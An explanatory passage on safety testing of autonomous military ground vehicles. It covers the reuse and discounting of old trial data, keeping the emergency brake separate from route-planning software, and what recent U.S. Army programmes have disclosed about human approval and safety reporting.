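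Developers can save time by running the new version on sensor recordings from the old trials to check whether it still detects the same people. The recordings are less useful for testing how the truck drives, because if the new version had braked earlier or taken another path, the sensors would have recorded different things.

Testers may count the old results in part. If they count each old encounter as half a new one, 3,000 old encounters count as 1,500, and they need 1,500 new ones to restore the 1 in 1,000 limit. The fraction is a judgement about how similar the versions are, so testers should choose it before seeing the new results.

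A better solution is to keep the emergency brake separate from the software that changes most often. Most of the brake's test results would then still be valid after an update to route planning. The developer would still have to check that the new routes did not take the truck into situations that the brake's tests did not cover.

### What have current programmes disclosed?

In mid-October 2026, four autonomous ground vehicles worked as a team at Fort Knox, Kentucky, to find, track and engage simulated enemies. Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon tests pack hunting with autonomous war robots* reports that a human operator had to approve any engagement. Oliverio reports that an anti-drone turret in the Army's August tests at Fort Bragg also needed human authorisation to fire.

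Requiring a human to approve weapon use is an important safeguard, but it does not stop a vehicle from running over a soldier. To judge that risk, outsiders would need to know how often the vehicles came near people, how close they got and how many times test staff had to stop them. The Army's 2022 trial of four-legged robots is a better model of safety reporting because the published report described which people the robots failed to detect and when evaluators had to intervene.

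A congressional watchdog reported in October that Pentagon weapons and other projects that use AI do not always closely follow the department's own guidelines (Eisner, 2026, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*). The projects it surveyed included target recognition, where a mistake could directly endanger bystanders.

Some programmes have responded to the difficulty by reducing what the software must do. Frederick notes that the Army had planned for the Bradley fighting vehicle's replacement to be able to operate without a crew from the start, but dropped that plan. Other programmes are moving ahead. In July 2026, the Army chose four companies to build prototypes that can breach minefields under fire while their operators are out of sight, and it plans to assess the unit in early 2027. Soldiers will follow through the gaps the machines open,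 so the assessment should count close encounters with soldiers as well as obstacles cleared.
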